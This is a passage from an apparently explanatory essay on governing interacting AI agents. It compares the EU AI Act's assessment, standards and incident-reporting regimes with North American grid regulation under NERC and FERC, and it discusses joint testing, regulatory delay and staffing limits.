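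The owner could test changes together once a month, but urgent security fixes would then have to wait or go in untested. Alternatively, the owner could run a quick automatic test for minor changes and a full test for major ones. Grid rules similarly let owners skip a relay study unless fault current has changed by 15%. A minor change is harder to define for an agent, since deleting a single sentence made such a difference in Chen's experiment.

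The EU's AI Act has a related test, under which a "substantial modification" to a system can require a new assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear which changes count as substantial when an agent adapts while in use. It concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace does not currently meet the Act's requirements.

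### NERC as a model

Someone would have to write and enforce such rules between companies. On the North American grid, NERC, a private non-profit, does most of this work. Electricity companies and other interested parties help draft its standards and vote on them. FERC, a government agency, then decides whether to approve them, and approved standards are binding. FERC can order NERC to write a standard but does not write it itself. Congress created this arrangement in 2005, after the major blackout of 2003.

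The arrangement brings in engineers who understand the equipment, and it can work quickly under pressure, as it did in 2026 on standards for data centres. But that pressure came two years after the first large disconnection in Virginia.

A common legal objection to industry-led standards is that companies gain too much influence over the rules that bind them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes this criticism of the AI Act, which relies on industry to help write technical standards and codes of practice. The paper warns that this reliance could weaken the constraints on agents.

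NERC's history partly supports the objection, since its recommendations to solar and wind plants stayed voluntary until FERC ordered enforceable standards. That history also suggests that a government agency with the power to demand rules can correct part of the problem. AI companies would probably need firmer supervision than utilities, because all utilities suffer when the grid fails, while an AI company may profit from a competitor's failure.

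The nearest American equivalent for agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, has no such power. NIST, the US government's standards institute, launched it in February 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative supports industry-led standards through voluntary guidelines and funds research on identifying agents securely when they interact with people or one another.

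### Does AI regulation cover interactions?

The AI Act mostly regulates single models and systems. Its duties take effect at different times:

- Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, with extra ones for the most powerful models.
- Duties for high-risk systems begin on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

A company that sells a team of agents as one product could probably have it assessed as one system. The gap is widest when agents from different companies interact. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points out that the risks emerge when people deploy agents together, though the model's developer, the system's designer and the user each contribute to them. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act "clearly falls short" here, because nobody has the information to assess the combined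 system. They suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, start by pooling the information that companies are already required to report.

The supporting documents leave the same gap. Gardhouse writes in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges risks that arise only from interactions, but does not explain how to reduce them or whether a model's developer is responsible. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. European standards bodies were aiming to finish the technical standards by the end of the year, and the drafts were expected to cover agents' autonomy and use of tools.

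Incident reporting is further along. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73 of the Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on September 26, 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for concentrating on one-off failures of single agents and assuming that each incident has one cause. A report that followed the draft would have no obvious place to describe a cascade like the one in 2011.

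### Secrecy and delay

Companies may refuse to share their models, as makers of grid equipment often do, but they could still take part in a joint test. A company can let a neutral tester send messages to its agent without revealing the model or its instructions, much as manufacturers did in the Best Paths study of power converters. That study also showed that problems found this way are hard to fix when the companies' data must stay secret. A tester could also learn secrets from an agent's behaviour. After enough trial negotiations, the tester would know the lowest price the agent accepts, so companies would have to trust the tester.

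Central review could also delay useful agents. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system when nobody can list everything it might do. The usual answer is to narrow the agent's task. Reid and colleagues raise the alternative of letting an agent build a track record gradually, as an apprentice does, although nobody can hold an agent responsible the way an employer can hold an apprentice responsible.

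A public reviewer would also need scarce specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom worked on enforcement. It paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offered $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

Regulators could reduce the burden by reviewing only agents that can do serious damage, such as those that control equipment or move large sums. NERC's proposed standards for data centres would similarly apply only to those of 50 MW or more. But a threshold for each unit would have missed Germany's rooftop solar systems, which were dangerous only in combination. A threshold for agents would therefore have to count together all the copies that run on the same model or follow the same instructions, even when they have different owners.
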